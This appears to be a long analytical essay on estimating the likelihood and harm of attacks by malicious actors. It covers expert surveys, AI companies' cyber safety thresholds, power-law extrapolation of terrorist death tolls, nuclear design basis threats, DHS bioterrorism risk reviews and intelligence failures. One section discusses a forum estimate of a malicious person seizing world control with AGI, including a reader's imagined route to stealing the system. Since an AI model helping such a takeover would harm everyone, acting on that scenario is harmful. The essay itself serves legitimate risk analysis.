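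SaferAI replied that the experts in its workshops found narrow questions easier to answer and agree on. It cited research from the 1980s and 1990s in which breaking up a question gave better estimates, though it admitted that this finding might not apply to its models. SaferAI also wants to know where the risk comes from, because defenders can't work out from a single total which stage of an attack to block.

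Roger did not think agreement on the narrow questions was much of an advantage. He argued that if experts agree on every input but not on the total, they must disagree about how the inputs combine, and that organisers hide this disagreement when they choose the formula themselves. The authors answered that experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and that narrow questions at least get them all to estimate the same thing. Both explanations are plausible, and an organiser could find out which is right in a given case by asking the experts what they had imagined.

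His strongest objection resembles Cox's: the models treat the factors as independent. More criminals will attack if attacks become very profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses become very large, so the damage per attack may fall. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there may be 100 or 1,000 attempts, with a 1% or 10% chance of success, and damage of $1 million or $10 million per success, and that the low and high values of each are equally likely:

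| How the factors are related | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| They are independent | $166 million |
| All three are high together or low together | $500 million |
| Attempts and success are high when damage per attack is low, and the reverse | $55 million |

Even if every expert answered all three narrow questions perfectly, the total could still be three times too high or too low. The paper accepts this point. It could represent the connections mathematically, but experts would then have to estimate how strong each connection is, and the paper leaves open whether bad estimates would be better than none.

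They also disagreed about nuclear power, which SaferAI uses as its example. American regulators published the first full probabilistic study of reactor safety in 1975. Critics attacked it, and the regulators withdrew their support for some of its findings in 1979. But the study had identified sequences of minor faults as a major danger, and one such sequence caused the Three Mile Island accident that same year. Roger thought the comparison with cybercrime was poor because a reactor estimate depends much more on the model. Cybercrime can also increase because it has become more profitable, which isn't true of valve failures.

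The worm study used both approaches, and they gave different answers. Multiplying the median estimates of its four second-wave experts gives a 38% chance of a major worm attack in a year, while the first-wave experts who answered the direct question put the chance at about 12%. This isn't a fair comparison, because the direct question covered only worms that do at least $10 billion of damage and went to a somewhat different group several months earlier. No one can check which figure was closer, because both apply to a world in which AI stopped improving. The direct method also produced the dollar totals that Halstead and Righetti rejected, so it wasn't obviously better.

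An assessor with enough time should probably ask for both overall and detailed estimates and investigate any large gap between them. SaferAI's researchers said they would like to do this, and to use the overall estimates to correct the detailed ones, but did not have the time or the money to pay the experts.

### Setting safety thresholds by expected harm

Some people want to base rules on these estimates. AI companies publish thresholds, which are levels of danger at which they promise stronger safeguards. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares three companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and finds that they measure different things. OpenAI's depend on what a model can do, such as attacking well-defended targets from start to finish. Google DeepMind's depends on whether the model would cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic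 dropped the cyberattack category in February 2026 without having set a threshold for it. One company can therefore release a model that another would hold back, without either breaking its promises.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, measured in expected harm per year. For each type of attack, an auditor would multiply the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success, once with the AI and once without it. The difference is the harm the AI adds. The auditor would add up the differences for all attack types and multiply the total by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. That number is 1 if the public can use the model through the company's servers, less than 1 if only selected customers can, and possibly more than 1 if anyone can download it.

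Suppose that without the AI there would be 10,000 attempts a year with a 1% chance of success, that with it there would be 15,000 attempts with a 2% chance, and that each success costs $1 million. The expected harm rises from $100 million to $300 million a year, so the AI adds $200 million. If the release number is 0.2 for selected customers and 2 for open download, the added harm is $40 million for selected customers and $400 million for open download. If the limit on added harm is $250 million, the company could offer the model to the public on its own servers but could not let people download it.

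This improves on a threshold based on ability alone because it gives the company credit for safeguards that work. But the decision in the example depends on the release number, and Anterola and colleagues say their evidence for such numbers is among the weakest they have. All the inputs to their cyber calculation are illustrative guesses. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a limit. They also treat the chances of passing different stages of an attack as uncorrelated, so Roger's objection about independence applies here too.

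A steady loss and a rare catastrophe can also have the same expected harm. An AI that adds $1 billion of fraud each year would score the same as one that adds a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster. A government might reasonably tolerate the first and forbid the second, since companies can insure themselves against ordinary fraud. California's law on advanced AI is closer to that view, because its $1 billion figure refers to damage from a single incident.

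It would be hard to tell afterwards whether a company had stayed within the limit. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. An AI that added $1 billion would raise the worldwide total by 0.2%, too small a change to detect in a figure that may be wrong by a factor of five. An auditor could check how the company did the calculation and whether its safeguards worked, but not whether the predicted harm had happened.

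## Putting probabilities on acts without precedent

Nobody has carried out an attack that killed a billion people, so there are no past cases to count. A forecast of cybercrime, by contrast, can be compared with last year's losses. An assessor can still estimate the probability of such an attack by extrapolating from smaller ones, multiplying together guesses at the probability of each necessary step, or asking specialists. Answers to the same question can differ by a factor of millions.

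### Extrapolating from smaller attacks

The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, almost six times as many as the next largest terrorist attack on record. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) investigated whether an attack of that size was an outlier. They removed September 11 from a database of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and used the remaining attacks to estimate how likely an attack that large was.

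They found that the sizes of severe attacks, those that kill at least ten people, roughly follow a power law. The share of severe attacks that kill at least x people is approximately:

(x / 10)^−1.4

Each tenfold increase in deaths therefore makes an attack about 25 times rarer. One severe attack in 25 kills 100 people or more, and one in 630 kills 1,000 or more. Most attacks are not severe, so the chance that any given deadly attack kills at least 2,749 people (their figure for New York) comes to about 2.7 in 100,000. Over the whole period, the chance of at least one such attack is:

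1 − (1 − 0.000027)^13,274 ≈ 30%

The far end of the curve depends on a handful of very large attacks. To test their influence, a computer drew 10,000 new lists of attacks at random from the original, allowing repeats, and fitted the curve to each. Nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 20% and 41%. When the computer also fitted the point where the power law began, the estimate was 35%. Two other curves, which fall faster at the far end, fitted the data about as well and gave estimates of 11% and 19%.

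Clauset and Woodard therefore put the historical probability at 11–35% and concluded that September 11 was not a statistical outlier. That range covers only the models' central estimates. A version that treated each weapon type separately gave 56%.

They also forecast the chance of another attack of that size between 2012 and 2021:

| Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal curve | Stretched exponential curve | Power law |
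|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% |
| 2,000 (about the 2007 level) | 19% | 31% | 46% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% |

The number of attacks changes the forecast more than the choice of curve does, and that number is hard to predict. It rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The outcome of one decade also can't settle which curve is right, because with 2,000 attacks a year, the three curves give a 54% to 81% chance of a decade without such an attack.

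The method assumes that the process producing attacks stays much the same. It leaves out who the attackers are and what they can do, and it includes the effect of police work only as far as past police work shaped the record. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) questioned predictions of rare events based only on history. Clauset and Woodard (2014), in their *Rejoinder*, replied that the worldwide pattern is surprisingly regular, given how much each attack depends on chance, and that small attacks may therefore be a good guide to large ones. This argument is reasonable for an attack six times the size of the next largest, but much weaker for one that kills everybody.

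### From three thousand deaths to eight billion

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, used the death tolls of past terrorist attacks to estimate the chance that terrorists cause human extinction. He fitted 111 types of curve to the tolls, measured as a share of the world's population, and put the annual chance at about 1 in 230 trillion. His *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024) also reached an "astronomically low" estimate for armed conflict, using deaths from 1400 to 2000.

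He thinks the largest events should count most because they are the closest in the data to extinction. In the conflict data, once annual deaths exceed about 0.1% of humanity, higher death tolls become rare very quickly, and a curve fitted only to the worst years continues that steep fall. In *Can a war cause human extinction?*, he criticises an estimate based on a plain power law, which gave any particular war a 3 in 10,000 chance of killing at least 8 billion people. He argues that power laws often overstate such risks because the probability of extreme events usually falls faster than a power law implies.

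Clauset and Woodard's curves show how much depends on this choice. Assuming 2,000 attacks a year, extending their power law for all attacks to 8 billion deaths gives an annual chance of about 1 in 20 billion. Attacks in which the attacker and target come from different countries follow a flatter curve, with an exponent of −0.93 instead of −1.4, and extending that curve gives about 1 in 10 million. Clauset and Woodard did neither calculation themselves. When Grilo's estimate is included, the highest figure is about 20 million times the lowest.

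Some readers objected that Grilo's method would give an absurdly low estimate for asteroids, since past deaths from them provide almost no information about the large ones that other evidence shows do hit the Earth. He replied that extrapolation gets less reliable the further it goes beyond the data, so his method suits wars much better than asteroids. By that standard, terrorism looks more like asteroids, because September 11 killed less than one person in two million worldwide, while the worst years of war killed more than one in a thousand.

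The record may also leave out the people an assessor most needs to understand. A biosecurity researcher argued on the same forum that someone who wants to wipe out humanity for the sake of other species may have no interest in killing a hundred people, because that would cause suffering without achieving his aim. He would not appear in the statistics until he could kill everyone. The deadliest biological attack by an individual or small group, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people, and an assessor can infer very little from that number about what such a person would do with a much better weapon.

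Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) approached the question in *Existential Terrorism* by describing three ways terrorists could cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation. In an existential attack, terrorists use a weapon that could kill nearly everyone, or provoke states into using theirs. In an existential spoiler, they sabotage protection against some other danger, for example by disrupting a mission to deflect an asteroid. In systemic harm, an ordinary attack has terrible side effects, perhaps because a government panics and removes the safeguards on a dangerous technology.

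A spoiler, such as sabotage of an asteroid mission, need not kill anyone directly, so we can't estimate its probability from a curve of past death tolls. But the sabotage matters only if an asteroid is coming. Kallenborn and Ackerman think the pathways to ending the world that need little capability generally need a great deal of luck, while those that need less luck need capabilities far beyond those of a typical terrorist group. They agree with Bostrom that a few individuals almost certainly want to end the world, but they think most of the pathways currently require a group, and that far fewer ideologies could persuade one to do it.

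They conclude that the likelihood is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. Grilo would agree, but the phrase covers a huge range of probabilities. An annual probability of 1 in a million means 8,000 expected deaths a year from extinction, while 1 in 230 trillion means about 0.00003.

Grilo's figure also isn't safe to use just because it comes from data. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that new technology has made the record useless, and the annual risk in that case is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is at least 1 in 10 million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the curve is wrong. Both inputs are guesses, though, and multiplying them introduces further problems.

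### Three guesses of one half

*Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, a forum post, estimates the chance that a malicious person would seize control of the world with artificial general intelligence. It assumes a "hard takeoff", in which AI becomes vastly more powerful in a short time. Three things would then have to be true: at least one malicious actor exists, at least one of them gets the code, and at least one who has the code manages to use it to take over. The writer thinks each is quite plausibly true and quite plausibly false, so he gives each a probability of 0.5:

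0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/8

Changing the guesses changes the answer a great deal:

| Probabilities | Chance of a takeover |
|---|---|
| All three are 0.1 | 0.1% |
| One is 0.1, the others 0.5 | 2.5% |
| All three are 0.5 | 12.5% |
| One is 0.9, the others 0.5 | 22.5% |
| All three are 0.9 | 72.9% |

Multiplying several probabilities of 0.5 doesn't give a neutral answer, even though each one can feel like a neutral way to say "I don't know". The result depends on how many conditions the writer divides the story into. He also discusses whether the actor could get enough computing power. If he had made that a fourth condition at 0.5, the answer would have fallen to 1/16, and a fifth condition for the hard takeoff itself would have lowered it to 1/32, without any new evidence.

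Each probability also has to assume that the earlier conditions are met, as with the stages of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme. If the three 50% estimates instead describe how likely each condition is overall, the chance that all three hold could be anything from 0 to 50%. It would be 50% if the conditions always occurred together, perhaps because the same carelessness caused them all, and zero if whatever caused one prevented another.

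Including a missing route raises the estimate, whereas adding a condition lowers it. For example, a malicious head of a company that already owns the system would not need to steal it. If the writer had given that route a separate, independent 1/8 chance, the total would have risen to about 23%.

One reader replied with his own chain of probabilities. He imagined that he knew Elon Musk's assistant and wanted to steal the system through Musk. He gave himself a 1% chance of meeting Musk, a 0.5% chance of then becoming a trusted ally, a 2% chance that Musk would be first to get the technology, and a 5% chance of managing to betray him. The product is 1 in 20 million. He thought he might improve that to 1 in 10,000 if he devoted himself to it.

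The 1/8 estimate is the chance that anyone succeeds, whereas 1 in 20 million is the chance that one man succeeds by one route, so the two can differ widely without contradicting each other. It would take about 2.7 million independent people with his chances to bring the total to 1/8, or about 1,300 with the better odds of 1 in 10,000. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world were worth considering, and 300 people with the better odds would have a combined chance of about 3%. If they all had to go through Musk, the total couldn't exceed 2%, because none of them could succeed unless Musk was first.

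Other readers disputed the first condition. One argued that anybody willing to sacrifice a lot to cause great suffering could already do more harm than a mass shooting, and that since we don't see this happen, such people must be very rare. Another pointed out that mass shooters typically have a history of trauma, a recent crisis and easy access to guns, and seldom an abstract wish to harm as many people as possible. The writer admitted he should have done more research, but still thought one person in 8 billion might be enough. That is a fair defence of the first 0.5, which may even be too low. But relying on one such person makes the second and third probabilities harder to defend, because if these people are that rare, it is unlikely that any of them is also a skilled thief who can beat every AI company.

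### What specialists say

In 2004 and 2005, the American senator Richard Lugar asked specialists how likely various attacks with weapons of mass destruction were. His staff chose 132 people, and 85 took part. Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, re-examined the results. For the following ten years, the respondents gave these probabilities:

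| Attack | Range | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosion in an attack | 0–100% | 20% | 29.2% |
| Major biological attack by terrorists | 0–100% | 20% | 32.6% |
| Major chemical attack by terrorists | 0–100% | 15% | 30.5% |

Booker and colleagues report that none of these attacks had occurred by the time they wrote. The people who answered 100% were therefore wrong, but the absence of attacks is much weaker evidence against the other answers. If the medians were correct and the three kinds of attack were independent, the chance of ten years without any of them was 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.85, or 54%. If the averages were correct, it was 33%.

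Respondents' median estimate for a major chemical attack was 15% over both five and ten years, which, taken literally, leaves no additional risk for the second five years. Slightly different numbers of people answered the two questions, and the average rose from 20.1% over five years to 30.5% over ten, so the inconsistency may come from using medians and not from any individual's answers. The question was also vague, because it asked about an attack with "numerous fatalities", which one respondent may have taken to mean 20 deaths and another 20,000.

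Lugar never claimed his survey was scientific. He wanted to draw attention to the spread of dangerous weapons, and he surveyed people he and his staff knew. Most of the documents that cite his figures omit this caveat. Booker and colleagues recommend that future surveys choose a representative sample, try out the questions first, and ask experts to explain their reasoning. These steps would remove some misunderstandings, but the experts would still have no past cases to test their judgement against.

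A decade later, *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) reported a survey in *Science* that also found a wide spread of opinion about biological attacks, and called this type of assessment "fraught with uncertainty". Some researchers put expert estimates inside a larger model, as in the worm study. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* combines them with historical cases, and estimates that certain advances in AI might raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%. The model makes it easier to see where the estimate came from, but the estimate's accuracy still depends on what the experts know.

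### Good forecasters and rare events

One way to judge specialists' probabilities is to check whether they are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time. David Mandel and Alan Barnes compared forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports with what later happened, and found them well calibrated on the whole. When the analysts erred, they mostly expressed more doubt than their record justified.

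This is encouraging for questions such as whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold. Such events are common enough for analysts to discover their mistakes and for researchers to count them. But nobody could check a forecast of 1 in 1,000 in the same way. Even if none of the predicted events happened, an analyst would have to make about 3,000 independent forecasts of that kind before researchers could conclude, with 95% confidence, that the figure was too high.

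Ordinary accuracy scores also give little weight to the mistakes that matter most here. If an attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance and an analyst says 1 in 100, his mistake adds only about 0.0001 on average to his Brier score, on which lower is better and always answering 50% earns 0.25. If the attack would kill 10 million people, the same mistake raises his estimate of expected deaths from 1,000 to 100,000. Correcting him for excess caution could be just as misleading, because a rule that pushes forecasts towards 0 or 100% may improve his record on ceasefires while turning a realistic 1% chance of disaster into 0.1%.

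### Deciding whether to raid

Even uncertain probabilities can be enough to make a decision. A primer for American counterterrorism staff works through an imaginary country where insurgents may be hiding. Its analysts consider three possibilities, and look for vehicles travelling between two places:

| Situation | Starting probability | Chance of seeing traffic | Lives lost if US forces raid | Lives lost if they don't |
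|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 30% | 10% | 20 | 0 |
| Sleeper cells | 50% | 90% | 100 | 200 |
| Active plot | 20% | 50% | 80 | 300 |

The overall chance of seeing traffic is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58. By Bayes' rule, traffic raises the probability of sleeper cells from 50% to about 78% and lowers the probability of no threat from 30% to about 5%. If the analysts see no traffic, the probability of no threat rises to 64%.

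The commander can raid whatever they see, raid only if they see traffic, or never raid. With traffic, the expected loss is about 92 lives if she raids and 207 if she doesn't. Without traffic, it is about 44 if she raids and 95 if she doesn't. To get the expected loss for a whole plan, she has to weight these figures by the chance of seeing traffic, 0.58, or none, 0.42. The primer adds them without the weights:

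| Plan | Published total | Recalculated with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Always raid | 135.76 | 72 |
| Raid only if there is traffic | 187.76 | 93.6 |
| Never raid | 301.06 | 160 |

The last column, which is not in the primer, corrects the published totals using the primer's inputs. One published total is impossible, because the expected loss from never raiding can't be 301 when the worst outcome is a loss of 300. The mistake doesn't change the ranking in this example, but it makes the published totals too high to compare with the cost of anything else.

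With these inputs, the commander should raid even if she sees no traffic, so she has no reason to wait for the observation. Waiting would be better if a raid on a country with no threat took more than 100 lives instead of 20, perhaps because it killed residents. With the original losses, waiting would also be better if the starting probability of no threat were between about 68% and 98% and the other two possibilities kept their relative odds. An analyst who puts that probability at 30% and one who puts it at 60% would therefore both recommend this raid, and they don't need to settle their disagreement first. They should spend their time checking whether the estimates of lives lost include everybody.

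### Whether to give a number at all

The best argument for stating probabilities is that an official can then find out which disagreements would change her decision. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance of an attack that would kill 10 million people. If the government will spend $10 million to save a life, the safeguard is worth buying when the annual chance of the attack is above 1 in 50,000. The official doesn't need to know whether the chance is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 5,000, because both are above that threshold. But she can't do much with "extremely low", because that could mean 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion.

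Kallenborn and Ackerman rate each pathway by the motivation, capability and luck it requires, rather than assigning it a probability. These ratings honestly describe what they know and help an intelligence agency decide what to watch. ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species*, likewise stresses the "deep uncertainty" about events that have never happened. A numerical estimate can hide that uncertainty. Lugar attached a clear warning to his survey, but most people who cited it repeated the percentages without the warning.

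Numbers can also make extreme measures look reasonable. If an official believes there is a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year, a policy that removes the risk will appear to save an expected 8,000 lives a year, and she may feel entitled to do terrible things to carry it out. Kallenborn and Ackerman worry that governments could use the fear of existential terrorism to excuse brutality. Refusing to give a probability doesn't prevent this, since a frightened government can act on the word "existential" alone. A stated probability at least gives opponents something to challenge, provided that the government also has to show where the number came from.

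An assessor should give a range, state the assumptions behind it, and say which of them would change the decision. The decision on the $1 billion safeguard depends on which of Clauset and Woodard's two power laws the assessor uses, but an official who saw only one result would think the data had settled it. If there are 2,000 attacks a year, extending the curve for all attacks to 10 million deaths gives an annual chance of about 1 in 1.8 million, which is too low to justify the cost. Extending the curve for international attacks gives about 1 in 21,000, which is high enough.

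## How established security fields make the same judgement

Nuclear regulators, homeland security officials, cybersecurity firms and intelligence agencies have been judging how dangerous different actors are for decades. Their methods differ, largely because people in some fields find out quickly when they are wrong, while people in others may never find out. For example, an insurer that underestimates fraud will know by the end of the year, but an official who prepares for an attack on a nuclear plant may go a whole career without seeing one.

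| Field | What is assessed | Evidence on intent | Evidence on capability | Is a probability given? | How results are checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security | The adversary a site must be able to defeat | Intelligence, past incidents, known motives | Numbers, weapons, skills, insiders | Not in the final description | Mock attacks, inspections, regular reviews |
| Homeland security | Which kinds of attack deserve the most money | Mostly expert judgement | Expert judgement, models of an attack's effects | Often | Outside reviews, since real attacks are rare |
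| Cybersecurity | How often organisations suffer attacks, and what they lose | Past choice of targets | Past attacks, known flaws in software | Yes, for common attacks | Comparison with later incidents |
| Intelligence warning | Whether a particular actor will attack, and when | Intercepts, informants, behaviour | Forces, weapons, exercises | Usually a level or a phrase | Later events, and inquiries after failures |

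### Nuclear security and the design basis threat

The operator of a nuclear plant needs to know what its fences and guards have to stop. In many countries the regulator tells it, by issuing a design basis threat, which is an official description of the adversary that the site must be able to defeat. The IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) explains how to write one. (The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which belongs to the United Nations system. Its guidance isn't binding, but many states use it.) There are five steps:

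1. The government decides which agencies are responsible for what.
2. Those agencies assess the national threat. They collect information from intelligence services, police, customs officers, plant operators and public sources, discard what isn't credible, and describe each potential adversary.
3. They turn this assessment into one or more design basis threats.
4. Operators work out how such an adversary might attack and design their security to stop it. The regulator judges whether the design is good enough.
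5. The agencies review their work, perhaps every 12 to 18 months, and sooner if something important changes.

For step 2, the guide lists 20 attributes. A few concern intent, such as the adversary's motives, its persistence, and whether its members would risk their lives. Most concern capability, including the number of attackers, their weapons, tools, money, and computer skills, what they know about the site, and whether anyone inside would help them. The analysts should also consider credible capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

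In step 3, the agencies drop every adversary that couldn't cause unacceptable radiological harm, and then any that has neither the motive nor the intention to cause it. The IAEA cautions that analysts must ignore the site's existing security when judging what an adversary could do. If they dropped a gang because the present walls would stop it, the operator could later remove the walls, since nothing in the design basis threat would require them. The IAEA also says analysts should hesitate to drop a highly capable adversary just because it seems to lack a motive, especially if they know little about it.

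An invented country might screen its adversaries like this:

| Adversary | Able to cause a disaster? | Wants to? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves who steal copper cable | No | No | Drop |
| Protesters who want the plant closed | No | No | Drop |
| An armed group of eight with a sympathiser on the staff | Yes | Yes | Include |
| A well-armed gang that nobody knows much about | Yes | Unclear | Include |
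| A neighbouring army | Yes | Possibly | Leave to the government |

A power company can't fight an army, so the government sets a level of capability above which it takes the main responsibility for defence. The design basis threat stays below that level.

The agencies then combine the remaining adversaries into types. They are supposed to choose attributes that could realistically occur together, so they shouldn't give the gang's weapons to the armed group unless the two might cooperate. Next they adjust the result for policy. Caution usually makes the imagined adversary stronger, and concern about costs makes it weaker. Finally, they tailor the adversary to the site.

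The guide's model form has spaces for the number of attackers, their funding, and whether they are willing to kill or die, but not for the probability of an attack. The IAEA does ask analysts in the national assessment to characterise the likelihood of adversaries' actions. The operator needs to estimate how likely its sensors are to detect this adversary and how long its barriers would delay it, and it can do both without a figure for the likelihood of those actions. In terms of the three-factor formula, the operator estimates vulnerability, and the government decides which consequences are unacceptable.

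This arrangement allows the defences to be tested without waiting for an attack. American nuclear plants face mock attackers at least once every three years, and if the attackers win, the operator has to fix the defences. But an exercise tests the site only against the adversary the government chose, and can't show whether that choice was right.

That choice also involves a judgement about probability, even if nobody writes it down. Suppose a government could require a site to withstand 16 attackers instead of 8. The extra security would cost $20 million a year and would cut the chance that an attack by 16 people succeeds from 80% to 10%. If a successful attack would do $50 billion of damage, and the government cares only about average losses, the extra security is worth its cost when the annual chance of such an attack is above:

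$20 million / (0.7 × $50 billion) = 1 in 1,750

A government that refuses to pay is acting as though the chance were lower. It may be right, but an outsider can't challenge its estimate if it has never stated one. (Outsiders often can't see the design basis threat either, because states keep it secret from potential attackers.)

Costs can also influence how regulators describe the enemy. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that American regulators had removed some weapons from a draft of this description after the nuclear industry objected. The Office thought this gave the impression that the regulators had based the threat on what the industry considered feasible to defend against.

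### What the National Academies found wrong

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has to decide which dangers to spend money on. It can't describe one adversary for one site, because terrorists could strike almost anywhere in the country. In 2004 a presidential directive required the department to assess biological threats every two years. Its first assessment, in 2006, ranked 28 biological agents by risk.

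The assessment used an event tree, a diagram that branches at each step of a possible attack. Experts estimated the probability that terrorists would choose a certain target, choose a certain agent, acquire that agent, and so on. A computer multiplied the probabilities along each branch and combined the result with an estimate of the harm.

DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to review this work. The council's review, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), reported mathematical and statistical mistakes that had corrupted results, probability models that were needlessly complicated, and more detail than the data could support. Five members of the committee gave an example of the last problem in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They wrote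 that the models of how disease spreads needed figures that nobody had for any of the agents, even anthrax. The results therefore looked much more precise than they were.

The committee's main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists like earthquakes, even though terrorists can change their plans in response to defences. Suppose terrorists are 80% likely to use agent X, which would kill 1,000 people, and 20% likely to use agent Y, which would kill 900. The expected toll of an attack is 980. A new treatment would cut deaths from X to 100. If the probabilities stay the same, the expected toll falls to 260, so the treatment saves 720 lives. If the terrorists hear about the treatment and switch to Y, the toll falls only to 900, so the treatment saves 80.

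Parnell and colleagues also claimed that the method would have made the risk of the September 11 attacks look insignificant. Experts would have given small probabilities to al-Qaeda's choosing the World Trade Center and to its choosing aircraft as weapons, and multiplying them would have produced a tiny number. This is a weaker argument. Any one detailed plot is improbable in advance because there are so many others, but the total risk can still be significant. If there are 1,000 possible plots and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, the expected number of attacks is 0.1. An analyst can avoid the mistake by adding up the branches, but she still has to find out separately how the terrorists would respond to the defences.

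The committee wanted the terrorists' choices to come out of the analysis instead of going into it. It suggested three ways to do this:

- a decision model, in which both the terrorists and the United States make choices and luck determines the rest
- a three-stage model, in which the United States invests in defences, the attacker sees them and picks the most damaging response, and the United States then limits the harm with what it has bought
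- a game-theoretic model, which also allows the consequences to vary at random

Two of the five authors, Gerald Brown and David Banks, later worked on attackers who do their own research and on adversarial risk analysis.

DHS objected that some of the recommendations went far beyond a review of methods and that it could not readily act on them. To support its use of probabilities, it supplied a poll of risk and decision analysts and a review of earlier studies. The poll shows that specialists disagreed about the method, but it couldn't show that the probabilities were accurate. In public, DHS promised to adopt "all credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later editions, which left it to decide which ones qualified.

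In 2010 another committee of the National Academies reviewed the department's risk analysis as a whole. It thought that treating risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence was sound in principle, but that DHS had applied the idea badly. It found that only the methods for natural disasters were yet adequate to support decisions, because nobody had tested whether the others were valid and reliable. It also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single measure of risk. Floods happen often enough for analysts to compare their forecasts with the damage, while terrorists' choices depend on what the government does.

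In 2023 the National Academies published a report on methods for analysing the risks of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon, so there is little direct evidence. The report discusses how to structure expert judgement and state the assumptions behind it, but gives no probability of its own. Earlier work had produced figures, but they were far apart. Matthew Bunn of Harvard built a model in 2006 whose illustrative inputs gave a 29% chance of nuclear terrorism in ten years. The political scientist John Mueller listed 20 obstacles that terrorists would have to overcome, and pointed out that a 50% chance of overcoming each would leave them about one chance in a million of success. The two figures measure different things, since Bunn's covers every attempt in a decade and Mueller's covers one, and there are no past attacks to show how much of the gap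 comes from the inputs.

### Where cyber incident rates stop

Ordinary cybercrime is common enough that analysts can count it. In the British government's 2025 survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack in the previous 12 months (mostly fraudulent emails), and about 1% had suffered ransomware.

Suppose an insurer covers 40,000 firms and 400 of them suffer ransomware attacks in a year. It can estimate the annual rate at 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9% to 1.1% if the attacks are independent. It doesn't have to ask what the criminals want or how skilled they are, because the count already reflects their intent, capability and opportunities. It can use next year's claims to check whether the rate has changed.

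Analysts can also check forecasts about individual weaknesses. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System, run by FIRST, an international association of security teams, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given software flaw in the next 30 days. If it gives each of 1,000 flaws a probability of 5%, attackers should exploit about 50 of them. If they exploit 10 or 200 instead, the system's designers can correct it within weeks, whereas analysts assessing doomsday cults have no such feedback to learn from.

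The same arithmetic gives a much less precise answer for severe attacks. Suppose an analyst counts two worldwide worms in 20 years, WannaCry and NotPetya. Her best estimate is one every ten years, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about one every 80 years to one every three years. Even this interval may be too narrow, because both worms depended on the same leak of hacking tools and an analyst might reasonably count them as one event.

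Cyber insurers have the best records of losses in the field, but they have chosen not to rely on them for the most damaging state-backed attacks. An insurer can pay 400 separate claims out of its premiums, but a computer worm might produce 20,000 claims in a week. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, has required its cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

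Counts of common attacks are also a poor guide to what the most capable actors would do. A state that could cause a national blackout may be saving its access for a war. Its attack rate is zero until then, so intelligence agencies have to judge its intent in some other way.

### Three misread actors

Intelligence agencies usually watch actors they already know about and try to warn of an attack in time to prevent it. The three cases below went wrong in different ways.

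In August 2009 Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, a group based in Yemen, nearly killed Saudi Arabia's counterterrorism chief with a hidden bomb. In November a Nigerian banker told the American embassy in Abuja that his son had come under the influence of extremists and might be in Yemen. The son, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, tried to bring down an airliner bound for Detroit on Christmas Day, but his bomb failed to explode properly.

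Before Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to bomb a flight to Detroit in 2009, American analysts knew that al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula hated the United States and could hide a bomb on a man. A Senate inquiry found that they had nonetheless concentrated on the group's threat to American interests in Yemen. An assessor who calls an actor "hostile" should therefore specify where and whom it would attack, just as one who calls an actor "capable" should specify what it could do. The inquiry also found mistakes in the handling of visas and watchlists, so judging the group's intent correctly might not have kept Abdulmutallab off the aircraft.

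Months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American and British intelligence warned that it was preparing to do so. Russia had massed troops, and later moved blood supplies towards the border, which a bluffing government has less reason to do. But many Western officials also expected Russia to win quickly. General Mark Milley, then America's most senior military officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, but Russian forces never captured the city.

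The analysts could count Russian tanks, but it was harder to judge how well the Russian army would organise a large invasion and how hard the Ukrainians would fight. American officials had made the opposite mistake in Afghanistan a few months earlier, when they expected the government's army to hold out much longer than it did.

French intelligence did not expect Russia to invade Ukraine. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, said afterwards that his country's services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. They were right about the cost, but the Russian government apparently expected an easy victory and acted on that belief. An analyst who estimates an actor's capability better than the actor does can still mispredict what it will do if she ignores how likely the actor thinks it is to succeed.

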